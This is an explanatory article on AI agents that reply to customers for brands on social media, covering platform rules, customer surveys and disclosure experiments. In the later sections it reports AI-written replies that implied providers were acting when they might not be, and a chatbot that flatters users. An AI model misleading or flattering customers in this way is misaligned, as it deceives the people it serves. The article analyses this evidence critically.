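# AI brand agents on social media: what the evidence shows about automated customer-service replies and user trust

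## What is an AI brand agent, and how does it answer customers?

An AI brand agent is AI software that writes replies to customers in a company's name, with or without an employee's approval. On social media, it answers comments on the company's posts, posts that mention the company, reviews and direct messages. Current agents generally run on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely next words. Companies buy them mainly because customers write at all hours and expect a quick answer.

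Companies were answering customers in public before AI brand agents existed. Until around 2010, organisations typically left online reviews and questions unanswered, according to *Webcare*, an annotated bibliography of the research (Kerkhof and Dijkmans, 2019). Researchers call these exchanges "webcare", and most take place in public. Employees wrote the replies, and they dealt with complaints about faulty goods, compliments, questions about the company's ethics and, in a crisis, crowds of angry strangers. Researchers were already training chatbots on Twitter exchanges in the 2010s, but the technology is now more widely available. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers businesses of all sizes an agent that it says they can set up in minutes.

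### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a customer, Dana, orders boots and receives two left ones. She posts on X (formerly Twitter) that she loves her new boots, both for the left foot, and tags the shop's account.

The agent first has to find the post. Programs read and write posts on X through its API, an interface for software, and the shop's program picks up Dana's post because she tagged the account. If she had only typed the shop's name, a keyword search could still have found her post, but X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid automated replies based on a keyword search alone. Customers who comment under a company's Facebook post don't need to tag the company. DM Champ, a vendor of messaging automation, sells software that detects each new comment on a company's page.

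The agent then sorts the post by topic and urgency. Dana's post belongs under "wrong item" and is not urgent. It is also sarcastic, so a program that looks for the word "love" would mistake it for praise. NapoleonCat, which sells a rival tool and so has a motive to criticize Meta's, notes that the built-in automations in Meta's business inbox rely on keywords and cannot detect sentiment. A language model processes the whole sentence and has a much better chance of classifying the post as a complaint.

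Meta lets businesses give its WhatsApp agent answers to common questions, web pages and files, and connect their own systems so that the agent can look up orders. According to WhatsApp, businesses can also add return policies and list topics the agent should avoid, and the agent draws on the company's Facebook Page, website and past chats. Past chats can contain expired offers and old mistakes.

On a public platform, the agent sees Dana's username, not her customer number, and X requires her express consent before the shop links her X account to its customer database. So at this stage the agent probably has the returns policy but not her order.

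The language model now receives the post, the relevant policy and instructions on tone, and generates a draft. A fluent draft can still be wrong, for instance by offering a refund where the policy allows only an exchange. Either an employee therefore checks the draft, or other software compares it with the shop's rules and screens it for forbidden topics. Vendors also offer ways to check the agent as a whole. WhatsApp gives businesses a test mode before launch and lets them rewrite the agent's answers afterwards, which mainly helps later customers.

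The agent can post an apology and a link to the returns page as a public reply, which anyone can read, but it has to handle anything that needs an order number in private. X tells companies not to ask for personal details in a public post and suggests adding a link that opens a direct message. Dana would see a one-line public apology with such a link, and in the private conversation the agent would ask for the order number, find the order and arrange for a right boot. DM Champ's product works in much the same way on Facebook, with a short public prompt before its AI agent takes over in Messenger. Other people reading the thread see only the public reply, so they can't tell whether the customer's problem was solved.

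If the agent cannot settle the matter, an employee takes over the conversation. Businesses that use Meta's agent decide when staff step in. According to TikTok's *About Message Assistant*, the platform's AI chatbot for businesses pauses when a customer explicitly asks for a person, and the business gets a notification. Once an employee has written, the chatbot stays silent only until the business has been inactive for three minutes, so it could apparently start answering again while an employee spends four minutes searching a warehouse system.

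Meta's *Messenger Platform and IG Messaging API policy* usually gives businesses 24 hours to respond to a customer's message on Messenger or Instagram, but allows seven days for replies written by a human agent. A case that takes most of a week to resolve therefore tends to need a person, even if software could have written the reply.

### How much of this runs without a person

Many automatic messages involve no AI. TikTok offers businesses a welcome message, suggested questions with set answers, and a keyword reply that is sent only when the customer's message contains an exact match. Meta's business inbox has similar instant replies and away messages. The business writes each text in advance, and every customer who triggers it gets the same words. People who complain about "chatbots" in a survey may well have one of these fixed messages in mind, which causes some confusion in research.

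With an AI-assisted reply, the software drafts or edits the text and an employee approves it before it goes out. For example, Sintra's *Facebook Commenter*, a product for small companies' Facebook pages, drafts replies to comments, and none appears until someone approves it. How carefully employees check the drafts must vary a good deal. One might rewrite every draft while another approves forty in five minutes, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference.

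Meta's agent and TikTok's Message Assistant both work in private messages and send replies without approval. Employees can watch TikTok's conversations in real time, but they see each answer only after it has been sent. Meta excludes several sectors, including finance, health, government and gambling, from its WhatsApp platform for larger businesses, which removes some of the customers a wrong answer could harm most. TikTok tells users that they are messaging with a virtual assistant, and as of May 2026 it was testing the product with a limited number of accounts in twelve countries.

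AI agents can also reply in public without an employee's approval, and X has detailed rules for such replies. A company needs X's written permission before it runs any AI reply bot, may send only one automated reply per interaction, and must let users opt out. Under X's developer guidelines, the account must also carry an "Automated" label and name its operator, and the bot may not impersonate a human. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the label shows users that the account "is not human-run". That description fits an ordinary company account poorly, because software may answer one customer and an employee the next.

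X tightened its technical limits on automated replies in February 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that programs can now reply to a post only when its author has mentioned or quoted the replying account. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, presented the change as a step against bots. The limit applies to self-serve API access but not to enterprise customers, according to OpenTweet's *Fix*, a help page from a vendor of posting software. The effect on complaints is probably smaller than it sounds. Dana tagged the shop, so its agent can still answer her. A small company can no longer use software to reply to people who complain about it without tagging it, but X's older ban on unsolicited automated replies already covered most of those cases.

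The best 2026 figure for how common these agents are covers only private messages. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than a million businesses use the company's agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales. This is Meta's own count, and it doesn't show how much work the agents do. A bakery whose agent answers one question about opening hours counts as much as a large retailer. Meta also reports over a billion active threads between people and businesses each day, but not the share that agents handle. There seems to be no comparable figure for public replies, and AI-assisted ones would be hard to count because readers see only the finished text.

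### What changes when the complaint is public

When a customer complains in public rather than in a private chat, onlookers can read the exchange. Kerkhof and Dijkmans treat these onlookers as what separates webcare from the call centre. The shop's reply to Dana can also encourage or discourage anyone else who is thinking of buying boots there.

Publicity also affects who gets an answer. In *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service*, Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann analysed more than three million tweets to seven large US airlines from September 2014 to May 2015. They identified complaints by comparing each tweet with lists of phrases typical of complaints and of compliments. When they read 8,700 of the results themselves, 84.5% were real complaints. The procedure yielded 173,662 opening complaints. The airlines answered 46% of them, from 36% at Southwest to 57% at American, whereas a call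 centre expects to deal with everyone who rings.

Customers with more followers were more likely to get a reply, and got it sooner, even after the researchers controlled for the airline, the day of the week, the content of the tweet and the number of complaints in the previous hour. The paper reports that the odds of a reply rose 5.5% for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of followers, which means about 2.7 times as many followers. However, the researchers got that figure by converting a probit coefficient to odds with a method that works only for logistic models. The logistic model they ran as a robustness check implies a rise of about 9% per unit.

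In that version, a customer with ten times as many followers had about 22% higher odds of getting a reply. For a customer with the average 46% chance, ten times the followers would raise it to roughly 51%, and a thousand times would raise it to about 61%. Having more followers helped, but many customers with few followers still got replies, and well-known customers were often ignored.

Tweets that mentioned other accounts besides the airline were less likely to get a reply. Gunarathne and colleagues connect this with the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. For example, if a passenger tags both the airline and its Wi-Fi supplier, the airline may leave the matter to the supplier. That explanation is reasonable for such cases, but it fits less well with the largest drop, which was for tweets that tagged only individuals besides the airline,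 such as friends, who were unlikely to be able to fix the problem. Staff may have read those tweets as remarks to the friend.

The data also don't show why followers mattered. The airlines may have had a policy, staff may have feared blame if a complaint spread, or staff may have thought better of popular people. The researchers could not see how much each customer was worth to the airline, but their separate survey found no sign that customers with more influence on Twitter spent more.

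The airlines' social media teams handled these complaints well before today's language models, so the study is evidence about how human employees respond. An AI brand agent could weaken the pattern, since an extra reply takes little effort and there is less reason to ration replies. Where employees still take the hard cases, though, those cases have to be put in some order, and whoever configures the software chooses whether to use the follower count visible on each customer's profile.

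### Engagement and trust

Engagement is what users observably do after a reply, such as answering it, reacting to it, visiting the company's page or buying something. Trust is the willingness to rely on the company or its agent. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and sometimes infer it from behaviour. Engagement data is much easier to collect because platforms already log it, so it is tempting to use engagement as a stand-in for trust.

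The airline study illustrates the danger of judging replies by engagement. Gunarathne and colleagues contacted 2,500 customers who had each received at least two replies, and asked whether the airline had solved their problem and how the conversation had left them feeling. Of the 559 who answered, 53.3% felt worse afterwards, 20% felt better, and only 11.45% said the airline had solved their problem. Many of these exchanges would have looked successful in an engagement log, because a passenger who writes five times about a lost bag generates more engagement than one whose bag turns up after the first reply. Longer exchanges were associated with slightly worse feelings, although the statistical evidence for that was weak. Feeling worse is not the same as losing trust, and fewer than a quarter of those contacted took part.

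Trust can also rise while engagement gets worse. Kerkhof and Dijkmans describe a study by Ma, Sun and Kekre of a telecommunications company on Twitter, in which replying improved the company's relationship with its customers but also brought in more complaints. Customers may have complained more because they had come to expect that it would help, which is a form of trust. In an experiment by Bhandari and Rodgers, a company's reply to criticism strengthened trust in the brand, which made people more inclined to buy, but the reply also had a direct effect that made them less inclined. This is only indirect evidence about engagement, because the experiment measured stated intentions rather than purchases. It does suggest that a company could win trust with a reply without increasing its sales.

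### How researchers estimate the effect of a reply

In a scenario experiment, participants judge an invented or borrowed exchange instead of one of their own. In a study by Van Noort and Willemsen, summarised by Kerkhof and Dijkmans, participants read a blog post about a car recall, followed by a customer's negative response. Those who also saw a reply from the carmaker rated the brand more highly. Researchers can vary one feature of a reply and randomly assign participants to each version, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the feature caused it. The drawback is that participants have nothing at stake if they say they would trust a company and are wrong about themselves.

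A natural experiment uses a real change that the researchers did not assign. Someone reviewing a hotel sees the reviews other guests posted in the preceding hours or days, some with a reply from the manager and some without. Wang and Chaudhry used such variation on travel websites and found that later ratings were higher when the visible replies answered negative reviews, and lower when they answered positive ones. This method observes real behaviour, but its conclusions hold only if the mix of replies each reviewer sees is close to random. The evidence for the airline follower result is weaker, because no outside event changed anyone's follower count and the researchers had to rely on statistical controls. Field trials avoid both problems by randomly assigning real customers to different replies, but a company must be willing to run them.

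Many natural experiments use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group exposed to something new and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that was not. Suppose Shop A turns on an AI brand agent for its public replies on 1 June, while Shop B's staff continue to write theirs. A researcher records the share of complaining customers who write back after a reply.

| | May | June | Change |
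|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A (agent from 1 June) | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Shop B (staff throughout) | 28% | 35% | +7 points |

The agent's estimated effect is 5 percentage points, which is Shop A's rise minus Shop B's: (42 − 30) − (35 − 28) = 5. Shop B had no agent but still rose by 7 points, perhaps because a courier strike gave everybody more to write about. A before-and-after comparison of Shop A alone would therefore overstate the effect at 12 points. Comparing the two shops only in June would also overstate it, at 7 points, because Shop A was already 2 points ahead in May.

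The calculation depends on the assumption that, without the agent, Shop A's figure would have changed by as much as Shop B's did (the "parallel trends" assumption). Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers look at earlier months. If the two shops' figures rose and fell together from January to May, the assumption is more believable. It fails if the strike hit Shop A's courier harder, or if Shop A held a sale in the same week.

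Even a sound estimate of 5 points would include the effect of everything introduced with the agent, such as faster answers, so it could not show that customers liked what the AI wrote. It would also measure engagement, which includes customers writing back to complain that their replacement item is wrong too.

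## What do customers say they want from automated replies?

For support issues, 56% of consumers preferred a human and 25% preferred AI alone in a July 2025 survey by Emplifi (2025), which sells AI software for managing companies' social media accounts. Yet 71% were satisfied or very satisfied with support they had received that involved AI. The survey covered nearly 900 US consumers who use social media frequently.

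Few other surveys specifically cover AI support on social media. Most are about customer service in general, including phone lines and private chat. People answer from memory or imagination, and nobody checks whether AI wrote the replies they have in mind. Emplifi's announcement also leaves out the exact questions, and a change of wording can change these percentages a lot.

### How both answers can be true

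In Emplifi's survey, 56% preferred a human and 71% were satisfied with AI support. These add up to 127%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 27% were satisfied with AI but still preferred a human. The 71% includes people who were only "somewhat" satisfied, according to CX Dive, a trade news site. Support that "involved AI" could also include conversations that an AI agent opened and an employee finished, in which case some of the satisfaction may be due to the employee.

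The satisfaction figure probably also overrepresents people who already liked AI, because those who dislike it can often phone the company instead and then have no AI experience to rate. CX Dive reports that in Emplifi's sample, nearly three-quarters of AI users were comfortable with AI answering basic product questions, compared with two in five non-users.

Satisfaction may also depend on the kind of problem a customer has. Suppose 100 customers write to a shop's AI agent. Eighty ask about opening hours or delivery times, and 80% of them are satisfied. The other 20 have a real complaint, and 35% of them are satisfied. Overall satisfaction is 71% (64 + 7 customers), but all 100 might still tell a researcher they prefer a person if they are thinking of a day when something goes wrong. Emplifi also found that 40% had stopped engaging with a brand after a bad AI interaction, and some of those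 people may well have been satisfied with AI support most of the time.

### Most people choose a person, whoever asks

Emplifi has an interest in finding that customers accept AI, while other sponsors have an interest in finding that they don't. AnswerConnect, a business-services company, runs a campaign for "people not bots". ServiceForge's *Keep Service Human* (2025) is almost certainly meant to promote human service, judging by its title. Metrigy, a research firm, has no such campaign.

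| Survey | Sample | Choice offered | Chose a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emplifi, published July 2025 | Nearly 900 frequent social media users, US | Human or AI-only support (wording not given) | 56% |
| ServiceForge, October 2025 | 6,000 people, polled by OnePoll | "would you rather speak to a real person, or AI?" (local services) | 85% |
| Metrigy, November 2025 | 503 adults, US and Canada | Human agent or AI agent | 84.9% |
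| AnswerConnect, April 2026 | 6,000 people, US, UK and Canada | Real person or AI | 85% |

Emplifi, the software seller, got the lowest figure, but its sponsorship may not be the reason. Its respondents were heavy users of social media, and 73% of them already used AI tools to find brands or products. ServiceForge asked about "speaking" to someone, which brings a phone call to mind. ServiceForge and AnswerConnect both report 6,000 people in October 2025, so they may have used the same interviews, and counting them as two separate confirmations would be unwise.

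Metrigy also asked whether customers would still prefer a person if either the person or the AI was certain to solve the problem. The share who preferred a person fell only to 80.1%. In Metrigy's next survey, in early 2026, it fell from 85% to 77%. Taken at face value, these results mean that doubts about whether AI can fix the problem explain only a small part of the preference, but some respondents may not have believed the assurance.

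YouGov is a polling company that doesn't sell chatbots, and its figures look even worse for automation. In its 2025 report *A deep dive into British customer service preferences*, chatbots are the preferred channel of 1% of Britons, although 18% use them. Social media is preferred by 1% and used by 11%. In YouGov's *How Americans prefer to contact businesses for customer service*, 1% of Americans prefer chatbots and 18% use them, while 4% prefer social media.

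The gaps between use and preference are partly an artefact of the questions. People can use many channels but name only one favourite, so nearly every channel will have more users than people who prefer it. Almost 70% of Americans use the phone for customer service, for example, but only 35% prefer it. The gap is much larger for chatbots, which have 18 users for every person who prefers them, against two for the phone. YouGov takes these gaps as a sign that companies push people into channels they dislike, but someone who prefers email may still be willing to use a chatbot.

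### Satisfaction looks lower in an independent survey

The closest independent check on Emplifi's 71% is the *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) from Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products and campaigns for consumers. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed a nationally representative panel of 4,073 US adults for it in September and October 2025. Just under half said they had encountered AI in a financial company's customer service chatbot. Of those, 36% felt generally positive about their experience with the company in that encounter, 42% felt generally negative and 22% had no opinion.

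Leaving out those with no opinion raises the positive share to 46%, still far below 71%. The subject may explain some of the gap, because a mistake at a bank can do more harm than a wrong answer about shoe sizes. Consumer Reports' sample also included people who rarely use social media. It isn't possible to say how much of the gap is due to sponsorship. Still, the independent figure should count for more as a description of the public, since Emplifi's applies at best to frequent social media users.

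Some software companies have published unfavorable survey results. Pegasystems commissioned YouGov to survey more than 4,700 consumers in North America and the UK. CX Dive's *Consumers prefer talking to people in customer service* reports that 46% said AI customer service "rarely" or "never" leads to a successful outcome. Qualtrics surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries for *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025). The failure in the title refers to the nearly one in five users of AI customer service who saw no benefit, so the rest presumably saw at least one. Qualtrics sells tools for measuring customer experience, so it may benefit from reporting problems.

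### Comfort depends on the task

In November 2025 the software company Adobe asked 1,005 US shoppers about AI customer service. According to MarketingProfs' *How People Feel About Customer Service AI Chatbots*, 61% were comfortable having conversations with it. When Consumer Reports asked about a "chatbot that can access your account and fix a billing issue", 35% of its respondents were comfortable.

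The sample in Adobe's *Future of conversational marketing* was young, with 51% millennials and 9% baby boomers. But Consumer Reports found no notable demographic differences in comfort with the situations it described, so the task is a more likely explanation than age. Giving a chatbot access to a bank account commits a customer in a way that talking to one does not.

In the Consumer Reports survey, 62% of respondents were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes the account if necessary, so the involvement of money alone doesn't put people off. Fraud alerts were also the only kind of AI encounter that most people who had experienced it rated positively. Perhaps people feel protected by a fraud alert but see a billing chatbot as an obstacle.

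The type of business seems to matter less than the task. Most of ServiceForge's respondents preferred a real person in every sector it asked about, from 82% for real estate to 89% for healthcare.

The link between experience with AI and comfort with it also varies by task. In Emplifi's sample, people with AI experience were much more comfortable with AI answering basic product questions. In the Consumer Reports survey, recent AI users were much more comfortable than others with AI driving directions, but not markedly more comfortable with AI in financial situations. A customer who uses AI every day may therefore still want an employee to handle a refund.

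That would help explain why rising AI use hasn't produced much enthusiasm for AI service. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of US adults who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Yet the share of people who preferred a real person in AnswerConnect's surveys went from 83% in October 2025 to 85% in April 2026. AnswerConnect calls this a growing backlash. Two surveys are weak evidence for that, but they show no sign of a shift towards AI.

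Customers seem more willing to accept AI when they can reach a person. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, both consumers and business buyers, in February and March 2026. Half said generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, and 87% said access to a person was essential. When Gartner asked people who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a person.

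The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of the 2,122 US adults in a Johns Hopkins University poll wanted a legal right to deal with a real person. Despite the headline, the question concerned medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, so it provides little evidence about customer complaints to retailers.

### Nearly everyone wants to be told

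Demand for disclosure, meaning telling the reader that AI wrote or helped write a reply, is high in every survey. In the Consumer Reports survey, 92% agreed that they wanted companies to tell them about any AI in their financial services, including 74% who agreed strongly. In the Rutgers survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted online in July 2026 and weighted to match the population, 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers.

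The gap between 92% and 76% is smaller than it looks because the Consumer Reports survey offered no neutral answer. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than 6% disagreed, so at least 18% took neither side. Among those who took a side, about 93% wanted disclosure, much the same as in the Consumer Reports survey.

Neither question was about replies on social media. Emplifi's was, but Emplifi gives two different figures. Its press release reports that 83% want companies to disclose when they use AI, while the web page for the full report, *AI in social media in 2025*, reports that 60% want to know when they are interacting with AI. These may be answers to two different questions, but in both cases a majority wants to be told. In a later Emplifi survey of more than 1,600 US and UK consumers, over 90% expected brands to disclose AI in their marketing, according to CXM's *Inauthentic Experiences Break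 Trust, New Survey Finds*.

Most US adults think healthcare providers should tell them about AI even when it handles only administrative tasks, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans say they should be told*, based on a June 2026 survey. Many people might therefore want even AI-assisted replies to be labeled, although none of these surveys asked about that case.

Half of Emplifi's respondents said that an "AI-powered" label would increase their trust in a brand. They were predicting their own reactions, and experiments that show people labelled and unlabelled replies can test that prediction better than a survey can.

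### What people say and what they do

Gartner also found that 49% of customers said they would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent service interaction. Gartner attributes the gap to bad past experiences, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative one. But some of the 49% may have had no chatbot to use, so the gap may partly reflect a lack of opportunity rather than reluctance.

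Gartner found that customers were about three times as likely to have used a third-party tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot in their latest service interaction. Use of third-party tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022. Many people who say they want a human are evidently happy to ask a machine first, but they prefer an outside tool to the company's chatbot.

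Stated preferences also don't show how long customers would wait for a person. Emplifi found that 47% of respondents would rather wait longer for a more human, empathetic response, but "longer" could mean ten minutes or two days. Someone who picks "a real person" in a questionnaire doesn't have to wait for one, so a customer writing at midnight about a 6 a.m. flight may choose differently.

People can rate only the AI they notice. Consumer Reports asked about encounters "as far as you know", so a customer who mistook a good AI reply for an employee's would not count it, while a clumsy bot is easy to recognize. Ratings of AI support may therefore understate the quality of the replies current models write. Some customers may also have been rating fixed keyword messages rather than AI.

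### Why two answers that move together don't prove an effect

Some researchers try to infer effects from opinions by correlating people's survey answers. For *Brand Reputation in the Age of AI*, Jesus, Besario and colleagues (2026) conducted an online survey of 600 people aged 18 to 35 in Metro Cebu in the Philippines. Respondents had to have used AI tools such as chatbots or recommendation systems. They rated companies' AI-driven customer interaction on five items and their own trust in brands on four.

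Ratings of AI interaction and trust had a correlation of 0.677, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among people who gave similar ratings to brands' social media engagement and sustainability messages, those who rated AI interaction one standard deviation higher rated trust about a third of a standard deviation higher on average (β = 0.324). Jesus and colleagues conclude that AI interaction, social media engagement and sustainability messages all enhanced trust.

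The study's data can't establish that. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same conversation with the same chatbot, but Ana tends to tick 5 on any questionnaire and Ben seldom goes above 3. Ana will score higher than Ben on both AI interaction and trust, even if the chatbot changed neither person's opinion of the brand. If enough people in a sample differ in this way, the two ratings will be correlated. This may have happened in the study, where ratings of AI interaction also had a correlation of 0.582 with ratings of sustainability messages, which have little to do with chatbots. Adjusting for the other ratings removes some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

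The influence could also run the other way, with people who already trust a brand judging its chatbot favorably. Or the company's service could explain both answers, because a shop that sends the right boots the first time earns trust and its chatbot gets easy questions. Everyone in the sample had used AI tools, so the results leave out people who avoid them altogether.

The study also estimates how much AI interaction raises purchase intention by increasing trust. It multiplies the coefficient linking AI interaction to trust (0.298) by the one linking trust to purchase intention (0.376), which gives 0.112. Resampling the data 5,000 times shows that this product's difference from zero is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that trust comes before purchase intention. With correlations this strong, a model with the two swapped would very likely also have produced a significant "effect".

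## Can people tell that AI wrote a reply, and what changes when they are told?

Readers generally can't tell an AI-written reply from an employee's, but in most experiments they think less of the reply or its sender once they learn that AI wrote it. The drop ranges from very large to undetectable, depending on what people are reading or hearing and what they already assume. Half of Emplifi's respondents, however, said they expected an "AI-powered" label to increase their trust. Most of the evidence comes from review sites, phone calls and imagined scenarios, and none of it from social networks.

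### Spotting an AI reply

Daniel Villanova and Javad Mousavi collected 16,393 health-care reviews and the providers' responses, all posted before tools such as ChatGPT were widely available, so people almost certainly wrote the responses. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 answer the same reviews. *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?* (Villanova, 2026) reports that the AI replies were more emotional and less analytic, but that consumers generally couldn't tell them from the providers' own.

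A difference that software can measure across thousands of replies may be of little use to someone reading one. Suppose the word "heartfelt" appears in 30% of AI replies and 20% of employees' replies. Over 16,000 pairs of replies, software would easily detect that difference. But if AI wrote half the replies, a reader who guesses "AI" whenever the word appears and "employee" otherwise will be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

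ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old. Current models can presumably imitate a clinic's receptionist at least as well, although readers have had years to learn how AI text tends to read. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that people are increasingly unable to recognise unlabelled AI text, even if they know a lot about language models.

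In 2024 and 2025, BrightLocal, a marketing-software company, asked consumers to choose between two unlabelled replies to a review. Both times they preferred the one written by AI, according to RetailWire, a retail news site. A choice between two replies can't show much about AI in general, because the AI's reply may simply have been warmer. In the 2025 survey, 46% also said they would suspect that a customer review was fake if it felt AI-written.

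Readers who can't recognise AI may still suspect it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which examines Amazon reviews, describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed with human-written content. A company's replies on Facebook or a review site are now a mix of both, so readers could also lose trust in an employee who happens to write in smooth, sympathetic sentences.

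### A label on health-care replies

Villanova and Mousavi also ran controlled experiments in which they told some participants that AI had written the reply. Those participants were less satisfied with it, and people who were less satisfied were also less likely to consider the provider in future. This happened with replies to both positive and negative reviews, so a clinic can't avoid the problem by using AI only to reply to positive ones. People who hadn't written a review also reacted badly, and they make up most of the readers of a public reply.

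The evidence that satisfaction affects which provider people choose is weaker, because it is only a correlation between two answers, and no participant actually had to find another dentist.

Villanova suggests that a company's savings would have to be immense to outweigh the risk, but adds that this depends on the market, the company's costs and how feelings about AI change. This claim is hard to judge without the size of the effect, which Villanova's summary doesn't give. A drop of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale would justify a very different decision from a drop of two points.

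According to Villanova, the negative reaction depends little on what the reply contains. Software that checks each draft would therefore not remove that reaction, though it might catch other faults the researchers found. ChatGPT-3.5 sometimes repeated sensitive medical details from a review, and sometimes implied that the provider was taking action when that might not have been true. Readers may well rate a reply highly if it promises that the head nurse is looking into a complaint, even if nobody has told the nurse, because they can't tell whether the promise is true.

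### Food-delivery complaints before and after the reveal

Generous promises also make the results that Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *When customers know it's AI* harder to interpret. They took 18 real complaints and the merchants' replies from food-delivery platforms in China and the UK, such as Meituan and Deliveroo, and had a generative AI model write a second reply to each complaint. Between October 2023 and January 2024 they recruited 180 people, 63% of them from China and most of them young.

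Each participant read three complaints, each with a reply from either the merchant or the AI. Participants guessed whether a person or AI had written each reply and rated it. The researchers then revealed the answer, and participants rated the reply again. The paper doesn't report how often the guesses were right.

| Quality rated | Satisfied with AI replies, before reveal | Satisfied with human replies, before reveal | Change for AI replies (p-value) | Change for human replies (p-value) |
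|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 66% | 55% | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| Redress (refunds, vouchers) | 70% | 58% | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Courteous, respectful treatment | 70% | 59% | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| Fair procedure | 65% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attentiveness | 67% | 63% | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Credibility | 66% | 65% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Ease of complaining | 58% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the reveal made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

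Before people were told who wrote the replies, the AI replies scored higher on every quality in the table. This is weak evidence of how well AI writes, because the two sets of replies offered customers different things. Going by the few keywords the paper gives for each reply, 14 of the 18 AI replies offered a refund, a replacement or some other compensation, compared with 6 of the merchants' replies. Sixteen AI replies included an apology, compared with one from the merchants.

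When a customer complained about old sashimi, for example, the merchant denied the problem, while the AI offered an apology, a refund and a free meal. The merchant referred another customer, who had vomited after eating, to a hotline, while the AI offered a refund and medical compensation. However, the prompt had told the model to consider apology and redress, and the merchants would have had to pay for whatever they promised.

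Given all that, the AI's lead is surprisingly small. If hardly any merchant apologised, it is odd that 55% of ratings of the merchants' apologies were favourable. Perhaps the keywords missed routine apologies, or participants rated their overall impression of a reply instead of each quality separately. A fairer test would give employees and AI the same refund budget and compare their replies.

Hao and colleagues conclude that people react negatively to AI's human-like language in emotional situations, especially once they know AI wrote it. Their statistical tests don't establish this. Telling people that AI wrote the replies significantly changed only one of eight ratings of those replies, the one for fair procedure. The table omits the eighth rating, for fairness of the outcome, which had a p-value right at the 0.05 threshold. The tests also combine routine and emotional complaints, so they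 can't show that the reaction was stronger for the emotional ones.

Ratings of human replies changed more. Four of the eight changes were significant, and satisfaction rose, particularly for apologies. With sixteen tests, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the reveal had no effect. A strict correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.003, and only the change in ratings of human apologies passes it. The evidence is therefore clearer that the reveal helped human replies than that it hurt AI ones. Readers seem to have valued a merchant's clumsy apology more after learning that a person had written it.

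The authors also treat the mostly non-significant results as support for the view that AI and human replies are equally good. But each test compares a reply's ratings before and after the reveal, and none compares AI replies with human ones. With only 180 participants, the study could also have missed moderate changes.

They also conclude that people who know AI well are more critical of it. Familiarity with AI was related to preference for AI replies (Cramér's V = 0.36), but that statistic measures only the strength of an association, so it can't show whether people familiar with AI liked its replies more or less. Some participants who were very familiar with AI did dislike its replies, but that is weaker evidence than the conclusion needs.

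### Disclosure in phone calls

The largest drop after disclosure comes from a study of sales calls made before today's language models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a call from a chatbot or an employee. The company sold financial services, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*). Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told at the start that they were talking to a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%.

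The undisclosed chatbot sold about four times as much as an inexperienced employee, and the disclosed chatbot sold about 20% as much as the undisclosed one. These figures imply that the disclosed chatbot sold about four-fifths as much as an inexperienced employee. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it used the same sales pitch.

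An AI label probably does less harm on a public reply than disclosure did on these calls. The company called people who hadn't asked to hear from it, and they could lose interest before the chatbot had explained anything. Dana, the customer with two left boots, has asked the shop for help, and she can read the whole two-line answer even if it is labelled.

A later phone experiment found a much smaller drop. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) tested a voice chatbot on 11,000 truck drivers who used a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech made up for some of the loss. The drivers had a good reason to stay on the line, because the calls were about work. The paper's manuscript number dates from 2022,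 so this chatbot is also almost certainly older than current models.

### When a label costs little or nothing

In several more recent experiments, a label did no harm. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants chatted with an AI system that tended to flatter them. A banner identifying it as AI did not significantly change how they perceived it compared with no banner, and every difference was tiny (under 0.08 standard deviations). A banner that warned of flattery lowered trust by up to 0.18 standard deviations. People who chat with such a system probably assume it is AI anyway, so they learned nothing new from the plain label. A customer who assumes that a shop's staff answer its comments would learn more from one.

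The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 participants read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Questionnaire ratings of trust and the number of subscriptions fell only with the detailed version. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the single line. Readers checked sources more often after both kinds of disclosure. This may be a sign of caution, but interviews suggested that they checked mainly because the topic interested them.

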